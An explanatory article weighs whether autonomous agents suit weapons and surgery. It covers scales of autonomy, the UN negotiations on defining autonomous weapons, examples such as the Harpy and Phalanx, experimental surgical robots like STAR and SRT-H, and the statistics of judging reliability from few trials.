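# Where autonomous AI agents are unsuited: the case of weapons and surgery

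## What does it mean to call a task unsuited to an autonomous agent?

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, without a person approving each one. Software agents write programs, search the web and arrange meetings. Armed forces and robotics laboratories are working on physical machines with similar autonomy, including weapons that find and attack a target and surgical robots that cut or stitch.

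Critics who call a task unsuited to an autonomous agent mean that a person should keep doing it, or at least keep making its important decisions, even where a machine is available. They have argued this longest about weapons and surgery, where a mistake may be impossible to undo. They give three kinds of reasons: too little data exists to train or test the machine, the task calls for moral judgement, or engineers do not know how to prevent certain failures. The strength of these reasons depends a good deal on what the machine does by itself, and people use "autonomous" for very different arrangements.

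### Automation, autonomy and advice

An automated machine runs through steps that a person fixed in advance. A missile that flies to coordinates its crew entered before launch is automated, and so is a robot that mills bone along a path a surgeon drew on a scan. The missile may correct its course throughout the flight, but it never chooses what to hit. Land mines are also automated. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) points out that a mine merely reacts to whoever sets it off and does not choose between targets.

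A machine becomes autonomous when it picks among possible steps. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area looking for radars, is a clear example. People chose the kind of target, but the Harpy finds the particular one by comparing the radar signals it detects with a stored library of hostile ones. It attacks a match without anyone confirming the attack.

Advisory software produces an output, and nothing happens until a person acts on it. Project Maven, a programme of the United States Department of Defense, marks objects in drone video and satellite images for human analysts. A program that outlines a suspected tumour on a surgeon's screen also gives advice. The difference between advising and acting matters for the argument because a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"*, their survey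 of military systems. For example, the worry that analysts will trust a list of suggested targets too readily does not apply to a weapon that picks its own target, because no analyst is reviewing its choice. The boundary does blur in practice, and Sari accepts that some advisory tools may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

### Handing over control by degrees

Autonomy also comes in degrees. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort software agents into five levels according to how much the AI model controls what the program does. In a "simple processor", the model's output has no effect on what the program does next; the program might just print it. In a "router", the model picks between branches that people wrote. In a "tool call", it picks a tool and the inputs to give it. In a "multi-step agent", it also controls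 whether to continue and what to do next. In a "fully autonomous agent", it writes and runs new code, so it isn't limited to a list of permitted actions.

Mitchell and her colleagues argue that risk to people grows as people cede control. Each added level of autonomy removes a point at which somebody could have caught an error, so an early wrong output feeds into the steps that follow. Guardrails cover only what their designers foresaw, and an agent that writes its own code can start processes outside them. Mitchell and her colleagues worry most about safety, and they name autonomous surgeons and missile systems as cases where a failed guardrail could kill people. They conclude that developers should stop short of full autonomy and build systems that leave people some control.

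Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this holds for every task. They collected descriptions of agents from product pages, industry surveys and news articles, identified fourteen values (accuracy, privacy, safety and so on), and reasoned about how each value is affected from one level of autonomy to the next. They did not examine individual tasks or measure how often agents at each level cause harm. For several values, including efficiency and relevance, their table lists a risk that "may or may not" increase. They also say that the balance of risk and benefit in partly autonomous systems depends on how complex the task is and what the people involved do. The result is therefore a plausible general tendency, and applying it to a particular task still requires a separate argument.

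The scale also fits weapons badly, because its levels track how much of the program the machine controls and leave out what the program is connected to. The Harpy attacks without anyone's approval, but it would fall short of the top level because it follows criteria that people wrote and creates no code. An agent that writes code all day on a sealed test computer would reach the top level, although it could hurt no one. The paper closes with an example from 1980, when American warning computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking one warning system against another. The episode is a good reason to keep a person between a warning and a weapon, but because those computers only gave advice, it is not evidence that risk rises from each level to the next.

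A different scale comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines each level by the role that remains for the user:

- an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time;
- a consultant gives feedback and directions while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential;
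- an observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

On this scale the Harpy's crew are at most observers, which seems much closer to the truth about the weapon.

The essay treats autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability. They can make a very able agent ask before every action, or let a crude one run alone on a small, well-defined job. A task may therefore be unsuited to an agent at one level of autonomy but suited to the same agent at a lower one. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, the essay favours the lowest level, with the user as operator. But it allows that full autonomy could be justified if the material is so complex that a user's interventions make the result worse, or if the agent works in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world.

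### The surgical scale

Surgical robotics has its own six-level scale, which engineers adapted from the one for self-driving vehicles. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, present it as a simplification of an international technical report that divides control into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. The table below uses their names for the levels, and its right-hand column gives the usual meaning of each in plain words.

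| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon controls every movement, often from a console (teleoperation). |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon operates; the robot steadies the instrument or keeps it out of a forbidden area. |
| 2 | Task-level autonomy | The surgeon hands over one short task, such as a row of stitches, and watches it. |
| 3 | Supervised autonomy | The robot performs longer parts of the operation and makes minor decisions under a surgeon's supervision. |
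| 4 | High-level autonomy | The robot performs a whole procedure on a plan that a surgeon approved; the surgeon can stop it. |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation and needs no surgeon. |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, Nagy and Haidegger explain, the surgeon has to recognise an adverse event and deal with it. From level 3 upwards, the robot has to detect the event and then either resolve it or prompt the surgeon to take over. A surgeon supervising a level 3 robot may therefore depend on it to alert them to a problem.

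A robot's level of autonomy doesn't show how hard its task is. A robot that moves pegs around a plastic training board and one that closes a wound could both be at level 2. Nagy and Haidegger therefore add separate scales for the task and the surroundings. The task scale runs from peg transfer to stopping acute bleeding, and the surroundings scale runs from a training board to living tissue that moves and changes shape. Mitchell and her colleagues have no equivalent scales, and without them it is hard to say which tasks are dangerous to hand over.

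### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) use similar definitions. Governments have been working on a shared definition in Geneva, in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's June 2026 draft, which Sari quotes, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without further action by its operator.

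The group adopted its final report, which includes a definition, by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A United Nations transcript records that shortly before the adoption, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how members understood the definition. It depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If military personnel choose a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, the weapon falls outside the definition because they 'selected' the target themselves. If they name only a class of target and the system determines which members of the class to attack, the weapon meets the definition. Meeting the definition does not make a weapon illegal. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group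 Reaching Critical Will, recounts that several delegations stressed in 2025 that prohibitions belong in another part of the text.

Negotiators argued for years about the word "select". The ICRC set out a wide reading in 2015, in which selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. On a narrow reading, selecting means only choosing which object to attack. The difference matters for weapons such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles with no operator input during the engagement. Sari describes a 2018 British statement that such a gun detects targets within limits set by its controller, but does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning.

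In May 2025 the chair removed "identify" from the definition, arguing that "select" already covered it. Some states objected that these are separate steps in targeting, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored the word. But requiring a weapon to do more by itself excludes more weapons from the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, explains that the chair tried to address this by adding a subparagraph under which a weapon can still count as autonomous when people set the characteristics of its targets beforehand. The ICRC (2026) called the resulting July draft workable and urged states not to narrow it.

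Sari's own view is that a machine never identifies or selects targets entirely by itself, because people always build the target profile, and that a definition should focus on who does which part. That seems right. With the Harpy, people specified hostile radars as the type of target, and the weapon determined which particular radar to attack. This division of work is the same whichever reading of "select" we adopt.

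### Three grounds for keeping a task from an agent

The most technical of the grounds is scarce data. Developers train and test these systems on examples, and they may have very few from the situations that matter most. Sari observes that militaries have so far used weapons like the Phalanx mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places with hardly any civilians. Even a long record of such use is little help in predicting how a weapon would behave in a crowded town. In surgery, Nagy and Haidegger found in 2022 that researchers had no agreed way to measure how well a robot performs. Investigators can check a measure of human surgeons' performance against years of practice across many people, but they had no comparable population of robots.

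Other objectors argue that some tasks require moral judgement. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. No sensor can measure whether harm is excessive, so somebody has to weigh lives against a military advantage. Surgery can also require moral decisions, and a robot could be excellent at operating and still be no help with them. Suppose a surgeon removing a woman's appendix finds a suspicious growth on her ovary. She is unconscious and consented only to the appendix operation. Removing the ovary might save her life, but it might also leave her unable to have children.

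Engineers also cannot yet rule out some failures, even in a machine that has done well in tests. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent might find a way around a guardrail, or that the way people specified the guardrail might cause trouble. For example, a weapon ordered to attack a certain type of radar could follow its orders exactly and hit a hospital with that type of radar on its roof. In the operating theatre, a level 3 robot that should call the surgeon when bleeding starts has to detect the bleeding first, so it won't call if the blood collects outside the camera's view.

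### Objections that better machines could answer

An objection to autonomy is contingent if it would lapse once the machine became good enough, and an objection in principle if it would stand however well the machine performed. Objections based on scarce data or unsolved safety problems are contingent, although the necessary improvement may be a long way off or may never arrive. Objections about moral judgement can be of either kind. Tests could overturn the claim that machines weigh civilian lives badly, but not the claim that no machine should weigh them, even one that always reached the answer a wise commander would reach.

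Sari's article describes both sorts. He considers it unrealistic at present for a weapon to run the whole targeting process on board, because it lacks the computing power, the connections and the ability to judge how reliable a source is, though all of that could change. He also discusses the ICRC's position that nobody may ever delegate legal assessments to a machine, which applies however fast processors become.

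People can support the same ban for either sort of reason. A treaty might allow a weapon to attack a human being only if a person has chosen that individual as the target. An engineer might support this rule because current sensors confuse surrendering soldiers with those still fighting. A philosopher might support it because she thinks it wrong for anyone to die on the output of a program. Both can sign the treaty without noticing that they disagree. If trials later showed that the weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, only the engineer would have reason to reopen it. People can likewise support a rule that a surgeon must stay in the operating theatre because robots may miss complications, or because patients may be entitled to a human being who answers for what happens to them.

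Authors do not always make clear which sort of objection they are raising. Mitchell and colleagues mostly weigh benefits against harms. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, a conclusion that new evidence could in theory change. Yet when they discuss artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-like abilities across the board, they write that humans should "always" keep some control, which is a stronger claim than this weighing can support. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* combines the two sorts of objection when it argues for keeping the user in charge of high-stakes work, citing both the consequences of inaccurate actions and the problem of accountability when no user is involved. Greater accuracy would reduce the harm from errors, but it would not settle who is accountable for those that still occur.

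## How much do weapons and surgical robots already do on their own?

Weapons that choose their own targets have been in service for decades. Most surgical robots in hospitals, by contrast, move only when a surgeon moves them, and the most autonomous surgical robots have so far operated only on animals or on organs in a laboratory. In both fields, what a machine does alone depends heavily on how predictable its surroundings are.

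### Weapons that choose within limits

A missile skimming towards a warship may leave the crew only seconds to react, so navies use automated systems to shoot it down. The Phalanx gun has one radar that searches for objects and another that tracks them. A computer works out an object's speed and course, and if these fall within the limits for a threat, the gun turns and fires. The second radar also tracks the shells, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The crew decide whether to switch on the automatic mode and can order the gun to hold its fire, but they don't choose which missile it shoots at.

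The gun can do this because its target is easy to recognise. Little else flies fast and straight at a warship, so the computer can usually pick out a target by its speed and course, without working out what it is. A friendly aircraft on the wrong course could still be mistaken for a target, so it matters when the crew uses the automatic mode.

The Harpy, which attacks radars, instead identifies its target by the radar's signal. A radar has to transmit to work, and each type transmits in its own pattern. The crew decide where to send the Harpy, when to launch it and which signals its library contains, but they don't know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one. The signal doesn't show what is next to the antenna, so before launch the crew have to consider what could be next to a radar anywhere in the area the weapon might search.

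Wood and colleagues list other missiles that select their final target themselves, including the anti-tank Brimstone and the American LRASM, which can pick a particular vessel out of a group of ships. They stress that these missiles operate within narrow settings that people chose beforehand, not over unlimited areas. If a crew sends a missile against a particular enemy formation, those human choices may even be enough to keep the missile outside the definition that governments negotiated in Geneva, although it would still select which ship in the formation to hit and therefore which sailors die.

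Some newer weapons recognise targets from images. One is the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace. According to a 2022 report that Wood and colleagues quote, its software learned from more than 800,000 images, and in an emergency the missile can lock onto a stationary target without its operator. Software trained this way is harder to inspect than the Harpy's library, which an engineer can read to see which radars it will attack. The practical way to find out what the trained software will identify as a tank is to test it on more images.

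### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, jamming drives the demand for autonomy. A pilot steers a small attack drone by the video it sends back, and Russian electronic warfare can cut that link before the drone reaches its target. Terminal guidance, which manufacturers also call "last mile" autonomy, guides the drone over the final stretch. Typically the pilot chooses the target by marking it in the video while the link still works. Software then finds the target in each new frame and steers the drone towards it.

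A drone that works this way doesn't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon system, because it never selects a target. Wood and colleagues accept that such drones will often fall outside the definition, but add that they can still act autonomously when human control breaks down. What a drone can do then depends on its software. One program might follow only the tank that the pilot marked, while another might look for a new tank if it lost the first. Someone watching from the ground could not tell which program the drone was running.

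There is little evidence about how the drones behave in combat. Wood and colleagues rely largely on what the firms say about their own products. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, offers a module that it says "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost", and another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, offers something similar. These descriptions show that companies were selling terminal guidance in 2025 and that jamming had created demand for it, but not how many drones carry it, how often a drone has finished an attack without its pilot, or how often it then hit the wrong target. Wood and colleagues warn that military secrecy meant they had to rely on some educated guesswork.

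Wood and colleagues' main examples from actual use in the Middle East are programs that only propose targets. Israel's Lavender ranks people and its Gospel evaluates buildings and other structures, and Israel maintains that a human approves every strike. These programs are not evidence that weapons in the region choose their own targets. Wood and colleagues describe no attack there in 2025 or 2026 in which a weapon did so, but much of the subject is secret, so this doesn't show there were none.

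Manufacturers are also working on aircraft that would take a broad goal and plan their own attack. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma are in development, mainly as "wingmen" that would fly under a human pilot's direction. In a test, the German firm Helsing gave its Centaur software full control of a Gripen fighter in air combat against a second Gripen flown by a pilot. A person aboard the software's aircraft supervised throughout. Helsing says the software had trained in simulated air combat and acted autonomously in the test. Wood and colleagues think swarms of coordinating drones may not be far off, but in February 2026 they still treated them as in development.

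### Surgical robots in hospitals

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared, for the first time or for new uses, from 2015 to December 2023. They rated 42 of the robots at level 1 for autonomy, four at level 2 and three at level 3, with none at level 4 or 5.

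The da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot, is in the large group with the lowest rating. It copies the movements that a surgeon makes at a console and performs no task automatically, which is level 0 on the scale set out earlier. Lee and colleagues started their ratings at level 1, so they put teleoperated machines in the same class as robots that steady an instrument. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, places most commercial systems at level 0. The disagreement is about labels, and if anything the count of 42 robots at level 1 overstates how much those robots do on their own.

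The seven robots above that level do quite different things:

| Robot | What it does by itself | Rating by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance (abdominal surgery) | Moves the camera to follow the surgeon's eyes | 2 |
| CorPath GRX (blood vessels) | Makes set movements that help to steer instruments through a vessel | 2 |
| AquaBeam (prostate) | Removes tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map | 2 |
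| TMINI (knee replacement) | Corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand | 2 |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 (prostate biopsy) | Proposes where to take samples and positions the needle guide | 3 |
| TSolution One (knee and hip replacement) | Plans the procedure and mills the bone | 3 |
| ARTAS iX (hair transplants) | Tracks hair follicles and lines up the tool that harvests them | 3 |

Lee and colleagues gave a robot level 3 if it could generate a plan for the individual patient. Nagy and Haidegger instead judge a robot by whether it has to notice when something goes wrong. The TSolution One's software works out a plan from the patient's anatomy, but during cutting the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool to make sure the robot is working properly. It might therefore rank no higher than level 2 on Nagy and Haidegger's test.

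Raters have also disagreed about the AquaBeam. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, rate it level 3 because it cuts without anybody steering it in real time. Lee and colleagues rated it level 2, which fits because the surgeon draws the outline and sets the angle and depth, and the water jet cannot go outside those limits.

The hair-transplant robot may be the most autonomous of the seven in the ordinary sense. Its maker says it examines each follicle, maps past and future grafts, and adjusts when the patient moves. Its mistakes are also the least serious, since the patient may lose only a few hairs from a bad choice.

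Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 cleared robots, including all three at level 3. Their count stops in December 2023. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, repeats that nobody has identified a level 4 or 5 robot in clinical use, but it relies on the same count, so it can't show what regulators have cleared since then.

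### Is bone milling level 3 or level 4?

In the perspective article *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) argue that patients have already been undergoing level 4 procedures for years without anyone calling them that. Their first example is laser surgery to correct eyesight. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and reshape the tissue underneath, following a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises.

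They make the same claim for robotic bone milling, which Lee and colleagues put at level 3. Before a joint replacement, the surgeon approves a plan and registers the patient's anatomy by matching the real bone to the scan. The robot then removes bone to make room for the implant. The two groups describe nearly the same division of work but assign it different levels.

This is because bone milling separates deciding from cutting, which usually go together in surgery. A surgeon working by hand does both at once, adjusting to how the tissue responds. Bone is rigid and holds still, so once the robot has located it, every point in the plan corresponds to a point in the patient. People can therefore make all the important decisions in advance and leave all the cutting to the robot. Gumbs and colleagues base their rating on who does the cutting, while Lee and colleagues base theirs on the robot's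 part in planning and the surgeon's power to accept or reject the plan.

Level 3 seems more accurate, because a level 4 robot on the usual scale performs a whole procedure, and milling is one step of a joint replacement. The claim is stronger for laser eye surgery, where the lasers do practically all the cutting. But in both cases a person has fixed the steps beforehand, so the machine's work is mostly automation in the sense explained earlier. Gumbs and colleagues concede that this sort of autonomy is "programmed rather than learned". That distinction doesn't matter here, though, because the Harpy also follows programmed rules and still chooses which radar to attack.

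Their boldest example is the implanted defibrillator, which works outside the operating theatre. It monitors the heart for years and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm, with no clinician involved, and they regard it as effectively level 5. Patients accept that the device makes this life-and-death decision by itself. However, it makes only that one decision, based on a narrow electrical signal, and does not have to navigate unfamiliar anatomy.

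A robot can also adjust to bone that moves. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery*, a review from July 2026, describes a dental robot that Guo and colleagues used after reconstruction of the upper jaw. It works out the position, angle and depth of each implant from a scan, then drills the holes and inserts the implants itself. An infrared system tracks small movements of the patient's head so the robot's arm can move with it. The robot can shift the whole plan with the jaw because the jaw keeps its shape as it moves, whereas soft tissue changes shape and can make a plan out of date within seconds.

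### Sewing a bowel that moves

Researchers have worked for years on the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which sews two ends of bowel together. According to the review *From the operating room to the cloud*, an early version did this in pigs under supervision in 2016 and made more consistent rows of stitches than surgeons working by hand. The 2022 version works laparoscopically, through small openings in the abdomen, which leaves less room to move and a more limited view.

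Khanna and colleagues describe how the robot works. One arm holds the sewing tool and the other holds the cameras. Markers on the bowel, visible in near-infrared light, help the robot find where the stitches should go and follow the tissue if it shifts. A neural network, a program that learned from examples, analyses the pictures and, as *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* explains, finds the points where the join should start and end. The program works out possible rows of stitches, and the surgeon picks one, changes it if necessary and starts the robot. The robot times its movements to the animal's breathing, and a force sensor helps it pull the thread to the right tension.

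STAR stitched bowel in four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that it placed the needle, spaced the stitches and caught tissue in each stitch more consistently than expert surgeons did in the same controlled setting. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in live animals STAR placed only 66.28 per cent of stitches correctly at the first attempt, with an average of 0.34 hesitations per stitch. An even row of stitches may therefore have taken many corrections, and each new attempt could injure the bowel.

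Khanna and colleagues rate STAR at level 3, but it had a lot of help. According to the technology magazine New Atlas, medical staff marked the tissue and gave the robot a plan to follow. Four pigs are also too few to show how often the robot would encounter bowel anatomy that its engineers had not anticipated.

### Learning to clip and cut

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, instead used imitation learning, training a policy (the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement) on recordings of people doing the task. They tested the policy ex vivo, on organs outside the body.

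The task is part of removing a gallbladder, where the surgeon has to clip and cut two tubes, a duct that carries bile and an artery that brings blood, before the organ can come out. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this part of the operation into 17 steps. The first is to grasp the neck of the gallbladder. Each tube then takes eight more: three clips and a cut, each followed by a return to the starting position for a new clip or another tool.

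A sequence this long is hard for a robot even if it is good at each task. If it succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins the operation, its chance of completing all 17 is 0.95 to the power of 17, or about 42 per cent. *SRT-H* (2025), the researchers' website, names this build-up of errors as one of the main difficulties in autonomous surgery. The researchers did not expect to eliminate small mistakes, so they concentrated on making the robot recover from them.

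To do this, they divided the work between two policies. The high-level policy produces two instructions in words, one for the current task, such as placing the next clip, and one corrective, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". A yes-or-no signal, the correction flag, determines which instruction goes to the low-level policy, which turns it into movements of the robot's arms. In one trial, the clip applier was about to close around both tubes, but the high-level policy issued a correction and the robot clipped only one. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person could also correct the robot by speaking to it.

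People taught the robot to recover by demonstration. Hansen and colleagues recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, roughly 20 hours in total. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, performed them by teleoperation. They carried out some tasks properly from start to finish, but in other recordings they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then corrected it. During training, the correction flag was on for this second kind of recording, which taught the policies how to recover from bad positions.

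Kim and colleagues then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, and it completed the clipping and cutting on all eight without human intervention. New Atlas reports that it took longer than human surgeons but achieved comparable results. It also performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, although none of the training recordings looked like that.

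Eight successes out of eight is weak evidence that the robot is reliable, because one that failed one operation in four would still get through eight in a row about one time in ten. The job was also easier than operating on a living patient, who breathes and can bleed to death. In the training recordings, people had already freed the duct and the artery from the tissue around them, which is a delicate part of the operation, and a third robot arm held the gallbladder in position. Hansen and colleagues had also left out about 10 per cent of the organs because their anatomy was abnormal, for example where the artery crossed the duct.

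Even so, SRT-H, unlike the bone-milling robot, detects when a movement has gone wrong and chooses another, which is part of what Nagy and Haidegger expect of a level 3 robot. The mistakes it corrected were its own small ones, such as a missed grasp. The trials give no reason to think it would recognise a complication in the patient.

### Living animals and humanoid robots

Learned policies have also operated on living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained one that completed three of four appendectomies in rabbits while a surgeon selected each phase of the operation. They also mention work by Long and colleagues, who trained policies in a simulator and then had a robot hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips in a live animal. *From the operating room to the cloud* (October 2026) still describes the evidence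 for AI-driven autonomous surgery as mostly preclinical, meaning it comes from work done before trials on people.

Some researchers would rather automate the surgeon's assistant than the surgeon. Khanna and colleagues describe a European project in which a two-armed robot learns to predict what an assistant would do next, such as passing a needle or taking one back. So far it has managed only simple tasks, picking up objects and putting them down. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that helped a surgeon through a simulated gallbladder operation, partly by holding the liver out of the way. The researchers compared it with human assistants at three skill levels, using the same surgeon throughout so that differences in technique would not distort the result.

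The surgical robots that attracted the most attention in 2026 had less autonomy than any of these. In July, ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reported that human-shaped robots, guided by surgeons, had removed gallbladders from pigs at the University of California San Diego. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robots were teleoperated. One senior surgeon performed both operations from a console, wearing a headset that showed the view inside the animal, and the robot reproduced the surgeon's hand movements with surgical instruments attached to its wrists. Software calculated how to move the wrists so that each instrument kept turning about its entry point in the abdomen, but the surgeon decided where to cut.

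Liang and colleagues tested whether a general-purpose humanoid robot is precise enough for surgery, with mixed results. The instrument lagged behind the surgeon's hand by about 156 milliseconds. When told to trace a circle 80 millimetres across, the robot strayed from the line by about 10 millimetres. On a standard peg-moving exercise, 13 surgeons took an average of 560 seconds with the humanoid, compared with 118 with a da Vinci surgical robot and 878 with hand-held instruments.

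The team completed both pig operations without switching to conventional surgery. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first and 32 in the second. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four in the second, partly because the animal's breathing and small shifts of the robot's base moved the entry points. In the second operation, some bile leaked and the liver bled, but the team controlled both. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and pulled back tissue in the first operation, but human assistants did most of that work.

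The surgeons did the clipping themselves with ordinary laparoscopic instruments because no available clip applier fitted the robot. SRT-H had done the clipping by itself a year earlier, using organs outside the body.

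## Why does scarce data make an agent hard to trust?

Developers may have too few examples to train a machine, or too few trials to show that it is safe. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut on eight gallbladders without help, learned from about 18,000 recordings, which is a lot for surgical robotics. Another 18,000 might have made it better, but anyone deciding whether to trust it would still have had only eight operations to judge it by.

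Training examples are easier to get than trials, because a person can produce one by doing the task by hand and developers can borrow more from other laboratories. A trial counts only if the machine itself does the job in conditions like those of real use.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of its operations, and that the result of one operation has no effect on the next. Its chance of getting through a single operation is 1 − p, so its chance of getting through n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still believable, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which the clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

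(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After eight successes, SRT-H could still have a failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but eight trials are too few to show that. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 operations, its developers would need about 3,000 operations without a failure. If one failed, they would need about 4,700 in total.

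Hospitals can trust a new surgeon without seeing 3,000 perfect operations because they have other evidence about her. She trained in the same way as thousands of surgeons whose results are on record, and her teachers can ask what she would do if the anatomy looked odd. By contrast, most of what anyone knows about how SRT-H behaves comes from operations on eight gallbladders.

Software does have one advantage over surgeons, because many robots can run the same policy and hospitals can combine their trials. But this only works if the policy stays the same and the robots stay alike. If developers retrain the policy after 2,000 operations, they can't simply assume that the old record applies to the new version. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project with more than 50 institutions, shows how robots can change. It compared several policies for stitching, and during the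 tests the instruments wore down and some cameras had to be replaced with slightly different ones. A policy called ACT then did worse than in its published results, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to those changes.

### When the surroundings change

The bound also depends on the trials resembling the work the machine will do later. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. Even a change that a person would ignore can make a policy fail.

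Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* with one of a surgical assistant's simpler jobs, which is to grasp the loose thread after each of the surgeon's stitches and pull it taut. They recorded 160 demonstrations on a cheap robot arm, using a silicone pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape. They then trained four policies on the recordings and gave each one 20 attempts at grasping the thread. Success rates ranged from 50 to 75 per cent.

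Wang and colleagues then removed the drape, so that the cameras could see the table and the clutter on it. The pad and thread were unchanged, but ACT's success rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent, and another policy, Diffusion Policy, fell from 65 to 10. Diffusion Policy made no coherent move towards the thread in nine attempts out of ten. ACT mostly misjudged the distance to the thread, and the researchers suspect that it had been using the background to judge depth. A developer who had tested these policies only with the drape in place would have had no warning of these failures.

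Real tissue causes a similar problem. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ACT on 500 demonstrations of picking up a surgical needle from a practice pad. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on the pad but in only one of 20 when the needle lay on a pig's liver and gallbladder. Doubling the pad demonstrations raised the score to 19 on the pad and lowered it to zero on the organs. With 20 trials each, these small changes could be chance, but the extra demonstrations did not close the large gap between the pad and the organs.

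More examples will not fix every failure either. In the thread-grasping study, every policy still misjudged depth in 20 to 35 per cent of its attempts after training on all 160 demonstrations. Wang and colleagues think the cameras didn't capture enough information about depth. If so, a better sensor would help more than more demonstrations would.

Success also depends on who is helping. The best of the four policies succeeded 75 per cent of the time when a tester held the thread still and nobody intervened. It completed 23 of 25 stitches alongside a surgeon, who could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper as she might for a human assistant. Even then, only three of the five rounds of five stitches went through without a serious interruption. The 23 successes are therefore evidence about the surgeon and the robot together, not the robot alone.

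### Appendectomies in live rabbits

Both shortages affected the rabbit appendectomies that Yee and colleagues reported in September 2026. Video is usually the only record of a surgeon's technique in ordinary keyhole surgery, so the team attached sensors to the shafts of hand-held instruments to record how each one tilted and turned, how deep it went and whether its jaws were open. A surgeon then operated on four living rabbits. This produced 1,003 recordings, and the team kept 849 of them, totaling 135 minutes.

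The 849 demonstrations are less varied than you might expect, because they all come from four rabbits in a single session. The surgeon rehearsed the cut several times in each rabbit with the electric current off, but could cut off each appendix only once, so at most four of the recordings show the real cut.

The team trained a policy on these recordings and ran it on four other rabbits in one day. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed control to the policy, but could take it back at any moment. The surgeon pressed a key to select each phase of the operation: approaching the appendix with the first instrument, lifting it, bringing up the second instrument, and cutting. In three rabbits, the policy carried the operation from the first approach to the end of the cut in 15 to 34 seconds. The electric current was on for three to five of those seconds.

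In the operation on the fourth rabbit, one robot arm started with its joints in an awkward position. A safety program stopped the arm before the policy could move it, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

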